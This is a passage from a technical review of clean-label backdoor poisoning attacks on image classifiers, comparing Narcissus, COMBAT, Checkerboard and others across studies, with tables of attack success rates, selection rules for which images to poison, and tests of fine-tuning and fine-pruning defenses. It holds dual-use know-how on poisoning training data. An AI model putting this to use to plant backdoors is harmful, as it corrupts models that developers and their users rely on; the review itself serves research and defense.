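| Yu and colleagues | A random half of the training set | About half | Adversarially trained classifier and two-layer network | Someone who holds a large sample of the final dataset |
| Narcissus | Target-class pictures and related public data | None | One surrogate | Someone who supplies one class |
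| Checkerboard | None | None | None | Anyone who can add pictures to the target class |

With the whole training set, an attacker can also train a trial model on the poisoned data and measure the attack success rate (ASR) before releasing the data. An attacker with images of only the target class must guess the ASR or estimate it on a substitute dataset, and that estimate may not carry over.

Checkerboard requires the least knowledge and still matched the optimized attacks on CIFAR-10. Narcissus requires more, and whether it is practical depends on how realistic those requirements are.

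### Public data that resembles the victim's

Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet for the CIFAR-10 victim, on CelebA for the PubFig victim, and on Caltech-256 for the Tiny-ImageNet victim. The two datasets in each pair share no classes.

The surrogate's classes overlap with the victim's even where their names differ. Tiny-ImageNet has no class called "bird", but it includes geese, albatrosses and king penguins, along with several breeds of cat and dog, two kinds of frog, and sports cars. The surrogate used to make the bird trigger for CIFAR-10 had therefore already learned to recognize some birds and many of the things the victim had to distinguish from birds. Similarly, the target class in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment was the bullfrog, and Caltech-256 includes frogs and toads.

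Using public pictures is fair, since an attacker who knows the target class and the general task could collect the same ones. But the experiments don't show how well Narcissus works when the public pictures are unlike the victim's, which might happen if the victim classifies a type of medical scan that hospitals rarely publish.

### How much tuning on the target class adds

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of epochs (passes through the target-class pictures) used to tune the surrogate and the number of steps used to optimize the trigger. They poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 pictures each time and averaged the ASR over three runs.

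| Trigger steps | No tuning | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.63% | 90.60% | 77.17% | 79.37% | 90.51% |
| 300 | 75.32% | 91.52% | 90.13% | 87.83% | 88.48% |
| 500 | 81.63% | 95.36% | 96.04% | 87.67% | 89.10% |
| 1,000 | 85.88% | 90.61% | **97.36%** | 85.74% | 83.80% |

With 1,000 trigger steps, the attack success rate rose from 85.88% without tuning to 97.36% after five epochs of tuning, then fell to 83.80% after fifteen. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, which leaves little loss for the trigger to reduce. They also conclude that more trigger steps give a stronger trigger, but the table supports this only for zero and five epochs. With fifteen epochs, 1,000 steps did worse than 150. Chance differences between runs probably explain some of this irregularity.

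The 97.36% ASR in the main results is the highest of these twenty figures, and Zeng and colleagues chose their default settings from this grid. A real attacker with only one class couldn't choose them this way, because measuring the ASR requires images from the victim's other classes. The lowest figure, 70.63%, is far above the 6.00% of the best competing clean-label attack, so the attack doesn't need exact settings to work. But an attacker who has to guess them should expect an ASR below 97%.

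The attack without tuning still uses target-class pictures to optimize the trigger, so its results don't show that an attacker can do without them. It is also unclear what the trigger represents. The optimization lowers the loss for the label "bird", but an untuned surrogate has never learned that label, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain which of its outputs stood for it. If that output was unrelated to birds, the trigger reached 85.88% without pointing toward the target class, which would fit the idea that Narcissus triggers work mainly because they are easy to learn.

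### The victim's own pictures as "representative examples"

In the Narcissus threat model, the attacker has only some representative examples of the target class. In the experiments, however, the attacker optimized the trigger on the victim's own pictures of that class. On CIFAR-10 this would be all 5,000 bird pictures, but Zeng and colleagues don't state how many they used and didn't vary the number.

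The trigger has not been tested when the attacker has 25 bird pictures instead of thousands, or pictures from a different source than the victim's. Both could matter, because the quirks of individual pictures would cancel out less over 25 pictures than over thousands, and pictures from another source may differ in lighting, framing or sharpness. The attack might still work, since it works with a surrogate trained mostly on other classes, but that is a guess.

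The closest evidence comes from a test by Xiang and colleagues in which each class had only 100 images. Narcissus failed on CIFAR-10 but did much better on faces. The victim also had much less training data than usual, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's smaller sample.

The gap matters less for an attacker who supplies an entire class, because they have all of its training pictures. Someone who adds a few photographs to a collection scraped from the web has the rest only if the collection is public and they can download it.

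The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0) as surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10. The ASR ranged from 82.05%, with an EfficientNet surrogate and a ResNet-18 victim, to 100%. Matching the surrogate to the victim gave no consistent advantage. Against an EfficientNet victim, an EfficientNet surrogate reached only 87.82%, while a GoogLeNet surrogate reached 100%. GoogLeNet was the best or joint best surrogate for every victim, and they link this to its being the most accurate classifier of the three. They did not test transformers, which proved harder to attack with COMBAT and Checkerboard.

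### Choosing which pictures to poison

Narcissus poisons randomly chosen pictures from the target class. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who supplies pictures from only one class could do better by choosing which ones to poison. They proposed poisoning the pictures that are hardest to recognize, because these change the weights more during training and the trigger gives the network an easy way to reduce its error on them.

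The usual way to find hard pictures is to train a model on all the classes and see which pictures it gets wrong. An attacker with one class can't do that, so Nguyen and colleagues propose two substitutes. The first uses a network that someone else has already trained, for example on ImageNet. The attacker runs each target-class picture x through it, records the features, and computes the score

s(x) = (1/k) × Σ d(x, xᵢ),

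where x₁ to xₖ are the k target-class pictures with the most similar features and d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The main experiments use k = 50. A typical airplane has many close neighbors and a low score, while an unusual one has a high score. The attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores and trains nothing.

The other substitute is a surrogate trained on the target class and public data. The attacker can keep the public classes separate or merge them into a single "other" class, limited to about the size of the target class so that the public data doesn't dominate. The attacker then poisons the target-class pictures on which the surrogate has the highest loss.

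Nguyen and colleagues tested these methods with three simple, unoptimized triggers: the BadNets patch, a faint cartoon image blended over the picture, and a wave pattern called SIG. They poisoned 5% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes. The figures are attack success rates for a ResNet-18 victim.

| Trigger | Random choice | Pre-trained network, no labels | Pre-trained network, with labels | Public data, separate classes | Public data, one class |
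|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10, 250 pictures* | | | | | |
| BadNets patch | 30.81% | 86.24% | **90.01%** | 75.57% | 82.34% |
| Blended image | 28.94% | 44.64% | **47.68%** | 43.40% | 42.99% |
| SIG | 50.28% | 76.35% | **81.65%** | 65.11% | 72.93% |
| *Traffic signs, 75 pictures* | | | | | |
| BadNets patch | 5.72% | **10.37%** | 6.83% | 5.77% | 6.22% |
| Blended image | 36.35% | 39.36% | 42.58% | 43.08% | **46.96%** |
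| SIG | 47.63% | **54.85%** | 51.76% | 43.56% | 49.07% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing which pictures to poison nearly tripled the success of the BadNets patch without changing the trigger or the number of poisoned pictures. On traffic signs, the gains were only a few points in most cases, and with SIG, choosing pictures using public data with separate classes did worse than choosing them at random. The pre-training data and the public data were both ordinary photographs, which resemble CIFAR-10 far more than they resemble traffic signs. This suggests that knowledge from public sources may help less when the victim's task is different.

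Knowing the other classes helped surprisingly little. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, an earlier method that ranks pictures by their loss on a model trained on all ten classes reached 87.62% with the patch, 58.20% with the blended image and 80.76% with SIG. The pre-trained network with labels reached 92.14%, 60.86% and 85.42%. For the version without labels, Nguyen and colleagues' comparison gives 66.45% with the blended image, but their main results list that figure for twice as many poisoned pictures. With 500 pictures it reached 52.90%, less than the method that used all ten classes.

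They also tested a smaller sample of the target class, which Zeng and colleagues did not do. With SIG and 250 poisoned pictures, an attacker choosing from only 1,000 of the class's 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures reached an attack success rate of 68.92%, against 76.35% when choosing from the whole class. Random choice gave 45.27% and 50.28%, respectively. Because SIG is a fixed pattern, this test measures only how a smaller sample affects the choice of pictures. A trigger optimized on that sample could lose more effectiveness.

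### Selection with an optimized trigger

The choice of pictures matters for Narcissus too. Nguyen and colleagues added its trigger to 25 CIFAR-10 pictures, choosing either random pictures or those that a pre-trained network ranked easiest or hardest. They ran a similar test on Tiny-ImageNet but did not report how many pictures they poisoned.

| Experiment | Easy pictures | Random pictures | Hard pictures |
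|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 13.06% | 56.16% | **89.65%** |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus | 1.88% | 90.40% | **95.78%** |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SIG | 2.87% | 13.80% | **38.54%** |

On CIFAR-10, carefully choosing which pictures to poison raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 33 points, though from a baseline well below the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues reported for random pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, it added only five points to a trigger that already worked, but almost tripled the ASR of SIG. Choosing pictures helps an attacker with a weak trigger more than one with a strong trigger, who may gain little.

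The results for easy pictures suggest that Narcissus is really a backdoor, with most of its success coming from the poison. A universal adversarial perturbation would fool the victim whichever pictures the attacker had poisoned, but poisoning easy pictures left the ASR at 13.06% on CIFAR-10 and 1.88% on Tiny-ImageNet. Poisoning target-class pictures shouldn't make a trigger less effective, so the trigger's ASR with no poison was probably no higher than that. This evidence is indirect, and it assumes that the trigger and its test-time strength were the same in all three tests. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much they amplified the trigger, if at all, so the evidence may not apply to the tripled trigger behind the 97.36%.

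It also shows that the network learns a Narcissus trigger more readily from pictures that are hard to classify. These pictures may still leave the network something to learn even after the trigger makes them easier to classify.

### Counting how often the network forgets a picture

During training, a network often classifies a picture correctly and later gets it wrong, which researchers call a forgetting event. Earlier work counted these events to find hard pictures. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, also considered which wrong classes the network chose, which they call category diversity.

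In a simple version of their score, each wrong class gets a weight equal to one minus its share of all the mistakes on target-class pictures. A picture's score is the sum of the weights of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target class is airplanes and the network mistook them for birds 600 times, for ships 300 times and for trucks 100 times. The weights are then 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A picture mistaken for a bird ten times scores 4.0. A picture mistaken twice for a bird and three times each for a ship and a truck scores 5.6, so the attacker prefers the second picture even though the network got it wrong less often.

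Despite the name, this formula rewards rare mistakes more than varied ones. A picture mistaken for a truck all eight times would score 7.2.

Wu and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared ways of choosing them. With a BadNets-style patch, the attack success rate was 37.24% for random selection, 71.74% for selection by forgetting counts alone, and 82.13% for the best of four versions of their score. With a blended image as the trigger, the rates were 53.41%, 71.05% and 84.88%. The best version differed between triggers, and one of the four did worse than forgetting counts with the patch. Reporting the best version after seeing the results somewhat overstates the method's advantage. In a fairer test, they applied a single version to nine CIFAR-100 target classes, and it beat forgetting counts on eight of them, by 0.6 to 21 points.

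Wu and colleagues got their most striking result by combining the new score with Narcissus. With two poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures (a global rate of 0.004%) and "airplane" as the target class, Narcissus reached 46.11%. Choosing the two pictures by the score raised this to 96.12%. They don't report the spread between runs, which could be large with only two poisoned pictures, or a zero-poison control for this experiment.

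The method also loses the advantage of Narcissus. Counting forgetting events and recording the wrong classes requires a model trained on all the victim's classes, and Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the original training set. An attacker with that much data could use COMBAT instead. An attacker might be able to count forgetting events while training on the target class and public data, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this, so the 96.12% doesn't show what an attacker with data from only one of the victim's classes can do.

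Another of their selection rules would work with pictures from one class. It compares each picture with and without the trigger and chooses those in which the trigger is hardest to see. For example, it puts a black patch on pictures that are already dark in that spot. With 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the ASR of a patch trigger was about the same under this rule as under random choice (21.33% against 20.47%), so the attacker can hide the trigger better with little effect on the ASR.

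### A user who supplies only their own photographs

Face recognition is the main example Zeng and colleagues give of an attacker with limited knowledge, and it fits their assumptions better than CIFAR-10 does. A user who uploads photographs of themselves supplies a whole class, so they have all the target-class images the victim trains on, and they can take as many more as they like to design the trigger. Public collections of other faces are easy to find. On PubFig, three poisoned photographs were enough for the attack to work.

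Without an optimized trigger, the same user would need many more photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tested SIG on a 50-person subset of PubFig, with an actor who had 322 training photographs as the target. Poisoning half of them, about 161, gave an ASR of 29.31% when they chose the photographs at random and 62.09% when they used a pre-trained network to choose them. Poisoning a fifth gave 13.20% and 24.92%. A user controls all of their own photographs and could poison half of them, but few people upload hundreds.

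The user also gains less than the example suggests, because the target class is the user. Poisoning your own photographs makes the system mistake other people for you, so an accomplice could enter a building under your name, but nobody would get more access than you already had. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that gives full authority to anyone wearing the trigger, a pair of sunglasses. That would require poisoned photographs of someone with full authority, which an ordinary user doesn't supply.

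Many face-recognition systems don't train on a new user's photographs. They run the photographs through a fixed network and store the features for later comparison, so adding a user involves no training that an attacker could poison. The attack applies where a developer trains a classifier with one class per person, as in both PubFig experiments, or where the user's photographs end up in the data used to train the fixed network.

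## Why reported poison rates and success rates disagree

Zeng and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 97.36% for Narcissus with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues ran the attack with 20 images and got 0.53%. Three other teams using 20 or 25 images got rates between these two, and the figures for COMBAT vary almost as much.

All the victim models in the table are ResNet-18 or a close variant. Trigger strength is the largest change to any pixel value, and a dash means the team doesn't give the setting alongside the result.

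| Who measured it | Poisoned images | Strength in training | Strength at test time | Target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | | | | | |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 48/255 | bird | **97.36%** |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 25 | – | – | – | 56.16% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 16/255 | airplane | 47.86% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | airplane | 0.97% |
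| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | airplane | **0.53%** |
| Xiang and colleagues | 20 (of only 1,000) | 8/255 | – | airplane | 6.93% |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 | 16/255 | 16/255 | airplane | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 | original setting | original setting | airplane | 92% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10/255 | 10/255 | airplane | 89.09% |
| *COMBAT* | | | | | |
| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 16/255 | airplane | **72.31%** |
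| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | airplane | 23.17% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | airplane | **6.08%** |
| Xiang and colleagues | 20 (of only 1,000) | 10/255 | – | airplane | 10.77% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10/255 | 10/255 | airplane | 97.73% |

Most of the low ASRs reported for Narcissus come from teams presenting a rival attack, who had little reason to tune Narcissus well. Zeng and colleagues developed Narcissus, so they had a strong reason to tune it, and they chose its default settings by comparing ASRs. This difference in effort probably explains some of the gap, but the experimental settings also differ in ways that affect the results.

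### Amplification at test time

Zeng and colleagues amplified the trigger threefold at test time. Huynh and colleagues did not, so that they could compare Narcissus and COMBAT fairly, and their success rate for Narcissus was 49.5 points lower with the same budget and number of images. The target class and the victim's training also changed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of amplification.

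Yu and colleagues provide a better estimate because they ran Narcissus with and without a magnified trigger. It reached 50% when they held the trigger to 16/255 throughout and 92% in its original setting, which they describe as needing a magnified trigger at test time. Zeng's own estimate for PubFig is a similar drop of about 60%. Tripling the trigger could therefore explain the whole gap between 97.36% and 47.86%.

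Yang and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They attacked each trained model twice, once with the trigger at its training strength and once at 1.5 times that strength, and changed nothing else.

| Training set | Poisoned images | Narcissus, same strength | Narcissus, 1.5 times | COMBAT, same strength | COMBAT, 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.53% | 0.97% | 6.08% | 23.17% |
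| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 11.42% | 25.48% | 4.77% | 13.65% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 8.29% | 9.04% | 36.45% | 53.35% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 10.25% | 19.23% | 57.68% | 85.43% |

Amplification helps most when the network has partly learned the trigger. It raised COMBAT's ASR by 28 points on IN-100 but added almost nothing to Narcissus's on CIFAR-10, where an ASR of 0.53% is about what a classifier's ordinary mistakes would produce.

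The 0.53% also works as a rough zero-poison control, because a Narcissus trigger that could fool an unpoisoned model at 10/255 or 15/255 should have fooled this one too. Zeng's statement that the trigger does nothing without poison therefore looks right at those strengths, unless Yang and colleagues produced a faulty trigger. No study in the table included this check at 48/255, the strength behind the 97.36%.

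The 56.16% from Nguyen and colleagues is hard to interpret without knowing how much they amplified the trigger. They say they ran the original attack "without any modification", which suggests that they tripled the trigger. If so, a team with no competing trigger fell 41 points short of the original result with the same number of images. If they didn't, their figure agrees well with the 47.86% from Huynh and colleagues.

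### The perturbation budget

Besides Zeng and colleagues, two teams varied only the perturbation budget for Narcissus. With 2,500 poisoned images, Huynh and colleagues got success rates of 89.09% at 10/255 and 70.12% at 4/255. With 500 images, Yu and colleagues got 16% at 8/255, 50% at 16/255 and 92% at 32/255. On a second architecture, VGG16, they got 20%, 60% and 92% at the same budgets.

The budget matters a great deal, but these two teams changed the trigger's strength in the poisoned images and at test time together. Yang and colleagues varied the two separately for Checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, strengthening the trigger in the poisoned images didn't help once the test trigger was strong enough. On IN-100 it helped somewhat. With 520 poisoned images and a test trigger of 24/255, the success rate was 89.21% when poisoning at 12/255 and 98.14% at 16/255. Nobody has published the same test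 for Narcissus or COMBAT.

The budget can't explain all of the disagreement. With "airplane" as the target, Narcissus had a success rate of 47.86% when Huynh and colleagues tested it at 16/255, but only 0.97% when Yang and colleagues tested it at 15/255. COMBAT's rate fell from 72.31% to 23.17% between the same two tests. The drops are similar, at about 47 and 49 points, so the cause is probably something that affected both attacks, such as the fainter poison, the five missing images or the way the victim trained.

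Zeng and colleagues reached a 30.6% attack success rate with 25 images poisoned at 2/255. Even tripling the trigger at test time would bring it to only 6/255. Yu and colleagues used 500 poisoned images and a trigger strength of 8/255 in both training and testing, but reached only 16%. Something other than the number of poisoned images and the trigger strength must explain the difference, and the surrogate and the target class are the obvious candidates.

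### Target class and surrogate

Zeng and colleagues used "bird" as the target class, while most of the other teams used class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. This choice could matter more for Narcissus than for other attacks because Zeng and colleagues trained their surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, which includes several kinds of bird but no airplanes. The surrogate may therefore have learned the features of birds better than those of airplanes.

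That is only a guess, because no team in the table ran Narcissus on both classes with the other settings fixed. There is also some evidence against it. Wu and colleagues, who combined Narcissus with a rule for choosing images, got a 46.11% success rate on "airplane" with two randomly chosen images, so the class alone doesn't make the attack fail.

More is known about the surrogate's effect. Zeng and colleagues tested different tuning and architectures, and the ASR never fell below 70.63%. A poorly chosen surrogate might therefore lower the ASR by about 27 points, far less than the fall to 0.53%. But they seem to have tripled the trigger in all these tests, which could hide how weak some triggers were. Without the tripling, a poor surrogate might lower the ASR much more.

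The other teams also built their surrogates differently. Yu and colleagues used VGG9, a smaller network than the original ResNet-18, to represent an attacker with little computing power. Yang and colleagues gave every attack that needed a surrogate a ResNet-18 to match the victim, which they considered a favorable setting. Xiang and colleagues kept the original recipe of Tiny-ImageNet plus five rounds of tuning and say they followed the official configuration, but their budget of 8/255 was half of what Zeng and colleagues used in their main experiments. Readers therefore can't tell which settings a team used just from its statement that it used the original ones.

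For the attack on celebrity faces, Xiang and colleagues trained the surrogate on 100 ImageNet classes, mostly animals and objects, while Zeng and colleagues had used other people's faces. Narcissus still reached 73.20% attack success, its best result in Xiang and colleagues' study. The public data may not need to resemble the victim's data as closely as the original experiments suggest.

### Training, choice of images and chance

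The victims' training schedules differ in almost every detail:

- Zeng and colleagues trained for 200 epochs.
- Huynh and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs, in batches of 128 images, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) starting at 0.01.
- Yu and colleagues trained for 150 epochs, also starting at 0.01.
- Yang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in batches of 256, starting at 0.1.

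It's hard to predict which training schedule favors the attacker. Yang and colleagues trained their victim models on each poisoned image half as many times as Huynh and colleagues did, but with larger steps. Yu and colleagues found that the ASR of their own attack was fairly high from the start of training and then leveled off, so the number of epochs may not matter much. None of the teams varied the schedule for Narcissus or COMBAT, so its share of the disagreement is unknown.

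The choice of images also matters, as Nguyen and colleagues showed by testing easy and hard images. A random draw of 25 images usually contains both, but the proportions vary between draws, so single runs are unreliable.

Zeng's, Nguyen's and Yu's teams each averaged three runs, and Yang's team averaged five. Huynh's team doesn't give the number of runs in its main paper. Only one of the Narcissus figures above, the 30.6% at 2/255, comes with a measure of spread, which is 8.12 points. If that is a standard deviation, the average of three such runs has a standard error of about 8.12/√3 ≈ 4.7 points. Chance can explain differences of about ten points between teams, but not differences of fifty.

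### Which test images count

Yu and colleagues appear to have counted the target class's own test images in their ASR, because they explain that it can't fall much below 10% when a tenth of the test images are airplanes already. If their victim classified nearly all triggered airplanes correctly, the ASR on the other nine classes would be

(0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 44%

instead of 50%. The correction is larger for weak attacks. Their 92% becomes 91%, while their 16% becomes about 7%.

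Sleeper Agent originally reported an 85.27% success rate with 500 poisoned images, but it tested the trigger on only one source class. Huynh and colleagues changed the code to test the trigger on all the other classes and got 60.90%, even though they poisoned 2,500 images. Their perturbation budget was a little smaller, so the wider test doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Two tables that may hold one measurement

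Yang and colleagues also published a comparison with 500 poisoned images, in which Narcissus reached 50.1%. This looks like an independent confirmation of the 50% from Yu and colleagues, but the other rows make that doubtful. Five attacks appear in both comparisons:

| Attack, 500 CIFAR-10 images | Yu and colleagues, limit of 16/255 | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 23% | 23.12% |
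| Invisible Poison (a learned trigger) | 73% | 73.1% |
| Narcissus | 50% | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 61.3% |
| The attack by Yu and colleagues | 93% | 93.1% |

Every pair agrees to within 0.3 points, although independent runs of such attacks usually differ by several points. The clearest example is the Sleeper Agent row. Yu and colleagues list 61% in their main comparison but 70% for the same test in their appendix, where 61% is the figure for a different victim model, VGG16. The 61% in the main comparison may be a mistake, so a new experiment would be unlikely to reproduce it.

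Yang and colleagues say they report each attack "under its published applicable CIFAR-10 setting", so they may have taken these figures from the earlier work. But Narcissus's published setting includes a stronger test trigger, and Yu and colleagues measured 92% success with it, not 50%. It is safest to assume the two tables contain the same measurement of Narcissus, made under a limit it wasn't designed for.

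The same comparison lists a 92.18% success rate for COMBAT with 500 images. Yu and colleagues didn't test COMBAT, so this figure must come from another source. It falls between the 72.31% that Huynh and colleagues got with 25 images and the 97.73% they got with 2,500.

### Later work that uses Narcissus as a test case

Researchers who build defenses would be well placed to replicate the attack independently, since they gain nothing from a weak attack, but they tend to use far more poison than Zeng and colleagues did. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which cleans images by passing them through a compressing network, tests Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. *SAGE* (2026), which cleans a training set with the help of verified examples, also poisons 1%, or 10% of the target class. Both use 500 poisoned images, twenty times the original 25. These papers show that Narcissus is still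 a standard test in 2026, but they can't confirm that 25 images are enough.

Results outside CIFAR-10 are just as mixed. On a 100-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, Yu and colleagues poisoned 0.8% of the training set, which is 400 of the target class's 500 images, and Narcissus reached a 2% success rate. About half of that probably comes from the target class's own test images. Zeng and colleagues reported 85.81% from 50 poisoned images on the full 200 classes, using a tripled trigger. Nguyen and colleagues also made the attack work on Tiny-ImageNet, reaching 90.40%, but they don't say how many images they poisoned.

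### What the rate is a share of

Authors use "poison rate" for different fractions. Huynh and colleagues measure it against the whole training set, so their 5% is half of the target class. Xiang and colleagues measure it against the target class, so their 0.2 is 2% of the whole set. Yu and colleagues use the target-class share in their theorem and the whole-set share in their experiments.

In active learning, the poison rate can also be a share of the unlabeled pool. The developer starts with a large pool of unlabeled images and pays people to label only those the current model is least certain about. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, attacked such a system with clean-label triggers and reported ASRs of up to 94% from poisoning 0.5% to 1% of the pool. The developer labels only 10% of the pool, so these percentages aren't the poison rate in the data used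 to train the model.

Zhi and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 pool of about 10,000 images, so a 1% poison rate means 100 poisoned images. The developer labels 1,000 images from the pool. Random selection would include about ten poisoned images, or 1% of the labeled data. If all 100 were selected, they would make up 10% of the labeled data, about as much as a whole class would normally contribute. The attack aims to get close to all 100 selected. The attacker has a copy of the current model, starts with target-class images on which the model's predictions are uncertain, and repeatedly alters them to increase that uncertainty. Only the number of poisoned images that reach training is comparable with the figures in the tables above.

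### Is a count more informative?

The number of poisoned images may predict attack success better than the poison rate does. Training usually averages the loss over a batch of B images, and each image appears once per epoch, so a poisoned image contributes 1/B of one training step per epoch. With batches of 128, 25 poisoned images contribute about a fifth of a step per epoch, whether the training set has 50,000 images or five million. The extra clean images in a larger set do, however, give the network more practice at recognizing the target class without the poison.

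Some results agree when compared by the number of poisoned images. Checkerboard needed 20 images on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8, with success rates of 95.72% and 100%, although the target class in CelebA-8 is nine times as large. Twenty images were too few for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 both in tests by Yang and colleagues, where they made up 0.04% of the training set, and in tests by Xiang and colleagues, where they made up 2%.

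Neither the poison rate nor the number of poisoned images is enough to explain the differences in success rate. Checkerboard needed 520 poisoned images on IN-100, while Narcissus did about as well with 25 in Huynh and colleagues' experiments as with 500 in Yu and colleagues'. These comparisons are inconclusive because the dataset or the research team changed along with the poison rate. A proper test would keep the poisoned images fixed and add clean images from the same source to the training set.

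The number of poisoned images is the better main measure of an attacker's effort, since someone who uploads images needs to know how many to upload. A defender also needs the size of the target class to know how much of it to inspect. With the count, the class size and the size of the whole training set, a reader can calculate the poison rate for either the class or the whole set, but a rate alone doesn't give the count.

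### What a claim has to state

Two ASRs are comparable only if both reports state the following:

- **Poison:** the number of poisoned images that reached training, the size of the target class and of the whole set, and how the attacker chose the images.
- **Trigger strength:** the largest pixel change in the poisoned images and, separately, at test time.
- **Target class:** which class the attacker chose, or the range of results across several classes.
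- **Surrogate:** its architecture, its training data, any tuning on the target class, and how many target-class images the attacker used to compute the trigger.
- **Victim:** its architecture, number of epochs, learning rate, batch size, augmentation and clean accuracy.
- **Test images:** which classes they come from, and whether the ASR leaves out the target class.
- **Control:** the ASR of the same trigger, at the same test strength, on a model trained without poison.
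- **Runs:** how many there were, how much they varied, and whether each one used a new draw of poisoned images.

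## What fine-tuning and model repair do to the backdoor

Many developers build an image classifier by downloading a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, replacing its last layer with one for their own classes, and continuing to train it on their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. If an attacker has poisoned those pictures, fine-tuning can plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning is also the simplest way to remove one, because a defender can continue training a suspect model on trusted pictures. The claim that a backdoor "works under fine-tuning" can therefore mean that a pre-trained network learned it from poisoned data, or that a poisoned network kept it after more training on clean data, and evidence for one gives little support to the other.

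### Planting the backdoor in a pre-trained network

Early in fine-tuning, every picture produces large gradients, including the poisoned ones, because the new last layer starts with random weights. With 100 classes, that layer gives each picture's label a probability of only about 0.01. This could reduce any protection from pre-training, which might otherwise help because a network that already recognizes birds has little to learn from a bird with a trigger on it.

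Yang and colleagues tested this with three networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S and the transformer Swin-T. They fine-tuned all the weights on IN-100 for 100 epochs, using the same 520 Checkerboard images and 16/255 budget as in their main experiment.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR, trigger at 16/255 | ASR, trigger at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 82.13% | 96.93% |
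| ConvNeXt-S | 83.19% | 84.51% | 97.68% |
| Swin-T | 80.98% | 79.21% | 91.56% |

These rates are close to the 83.76% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so pre-training on more than a million clean images gave no visible protection. The attack succeeded nearly as often on the transformer as on the other two models, though it had succeeded far less often on transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that those transformers had too little data, but the dataset and the number of poisoned images also changed.

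Yang and colleagues point out that the networks in this test had already seen the IN-100 classes during pre-training. Developers usually fine-tune on new classes, so the result may not carry over. The attacker also had to poison 40% of the target class.

Luo and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment with an optimized trigger. They also started from an ImageNet network, a ResNet-18, and fine-tuned it on ten ImageNet classes for one epoch. With 5% of the training set poisoned, roughly half of the target class, the ASR was 98.98% at a trigger strength of 30/255. Clean accuracy was 97.98%, compared with 98.32% without poison. Under the same conditions, the label-consistent attack reached an ASR of 15.03%, and a random noise pattern at 40/255 reached 41.29%.

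Luo and colleagues design their triggers to have some success even on a clean model, so part of that 98.98% doesn't come from fine-tuning on poisoned data. The attacker also trained the trigger generator against the victim's pre-trained network, which is realistic only if the developer starts from a popular public download.

There seems to be no such test of Narcissus or COMBAT. Narcissus might suit this setting well, because the attacker could use the public network as the surrogate.

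A backdoor learned during fine-tuning may also be easier to isolate. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of BadNets images in two ResNet-18 networks. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in the pre-trained network but mixed with the clean images in the network trained from scratch. But BadNets images carry false labels, and correctly labeled poisoned images may mix with the clean ones in both networks.

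### Why clean fine-tuning may miss the trigger

A defender's trusted images don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalize the network for responding to it. Fine-tuning can weaken the trigger only indirectly, by changing weights that the trigger relies on. A trained network already assigns a probability near 1 to the correct class for most trusted images, so the gradients are small and light fine-tuning changes very little.

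A higher learning rate in fine-tuning moves the weights further. The trusted pictures keep restoring the features of real birds and trucks but not the response to the trigger, so that response should fade first. Accuracy also falls, because a small set of trusted pictures only partly restores the ordinary features.

In fine-pruning, the defender removes the neurons that stay inactive on trusted pictures, then fine-tunes the model. The theory is that a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary pictures don't use.

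Zeng and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a CIFAR-10 model trained with 25 poisoned images, which started with 95.34% accuracy and a 97.10% ASR. They used 1,000 trusted images and tried two learning rates and two fine-tuning schedules. The ASR stayed between 90.8% and 96.5%, and accuracy between 94.1% and 95.0%. Any learning rate above 0.01 reduced the model to random guessing.

The study suggests that pruning inactive neurons misses the Narcissus trigger because the trigger activates the same neurons as real birds. This is plausible, but the study did not compare the neurons. The strongest setting lowered the attack success rate by 6.3 points and accuracy by only 0.3 points, which suggests that the repair hardly changed the network.

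### A test in which fine-tuning removed Narcissus

Yu and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned eight poisoned CIFAR-10 models on clean data. Each model's training set contained 500 poisoned images, and the trigger was limited to 16/255 in both training and testing.

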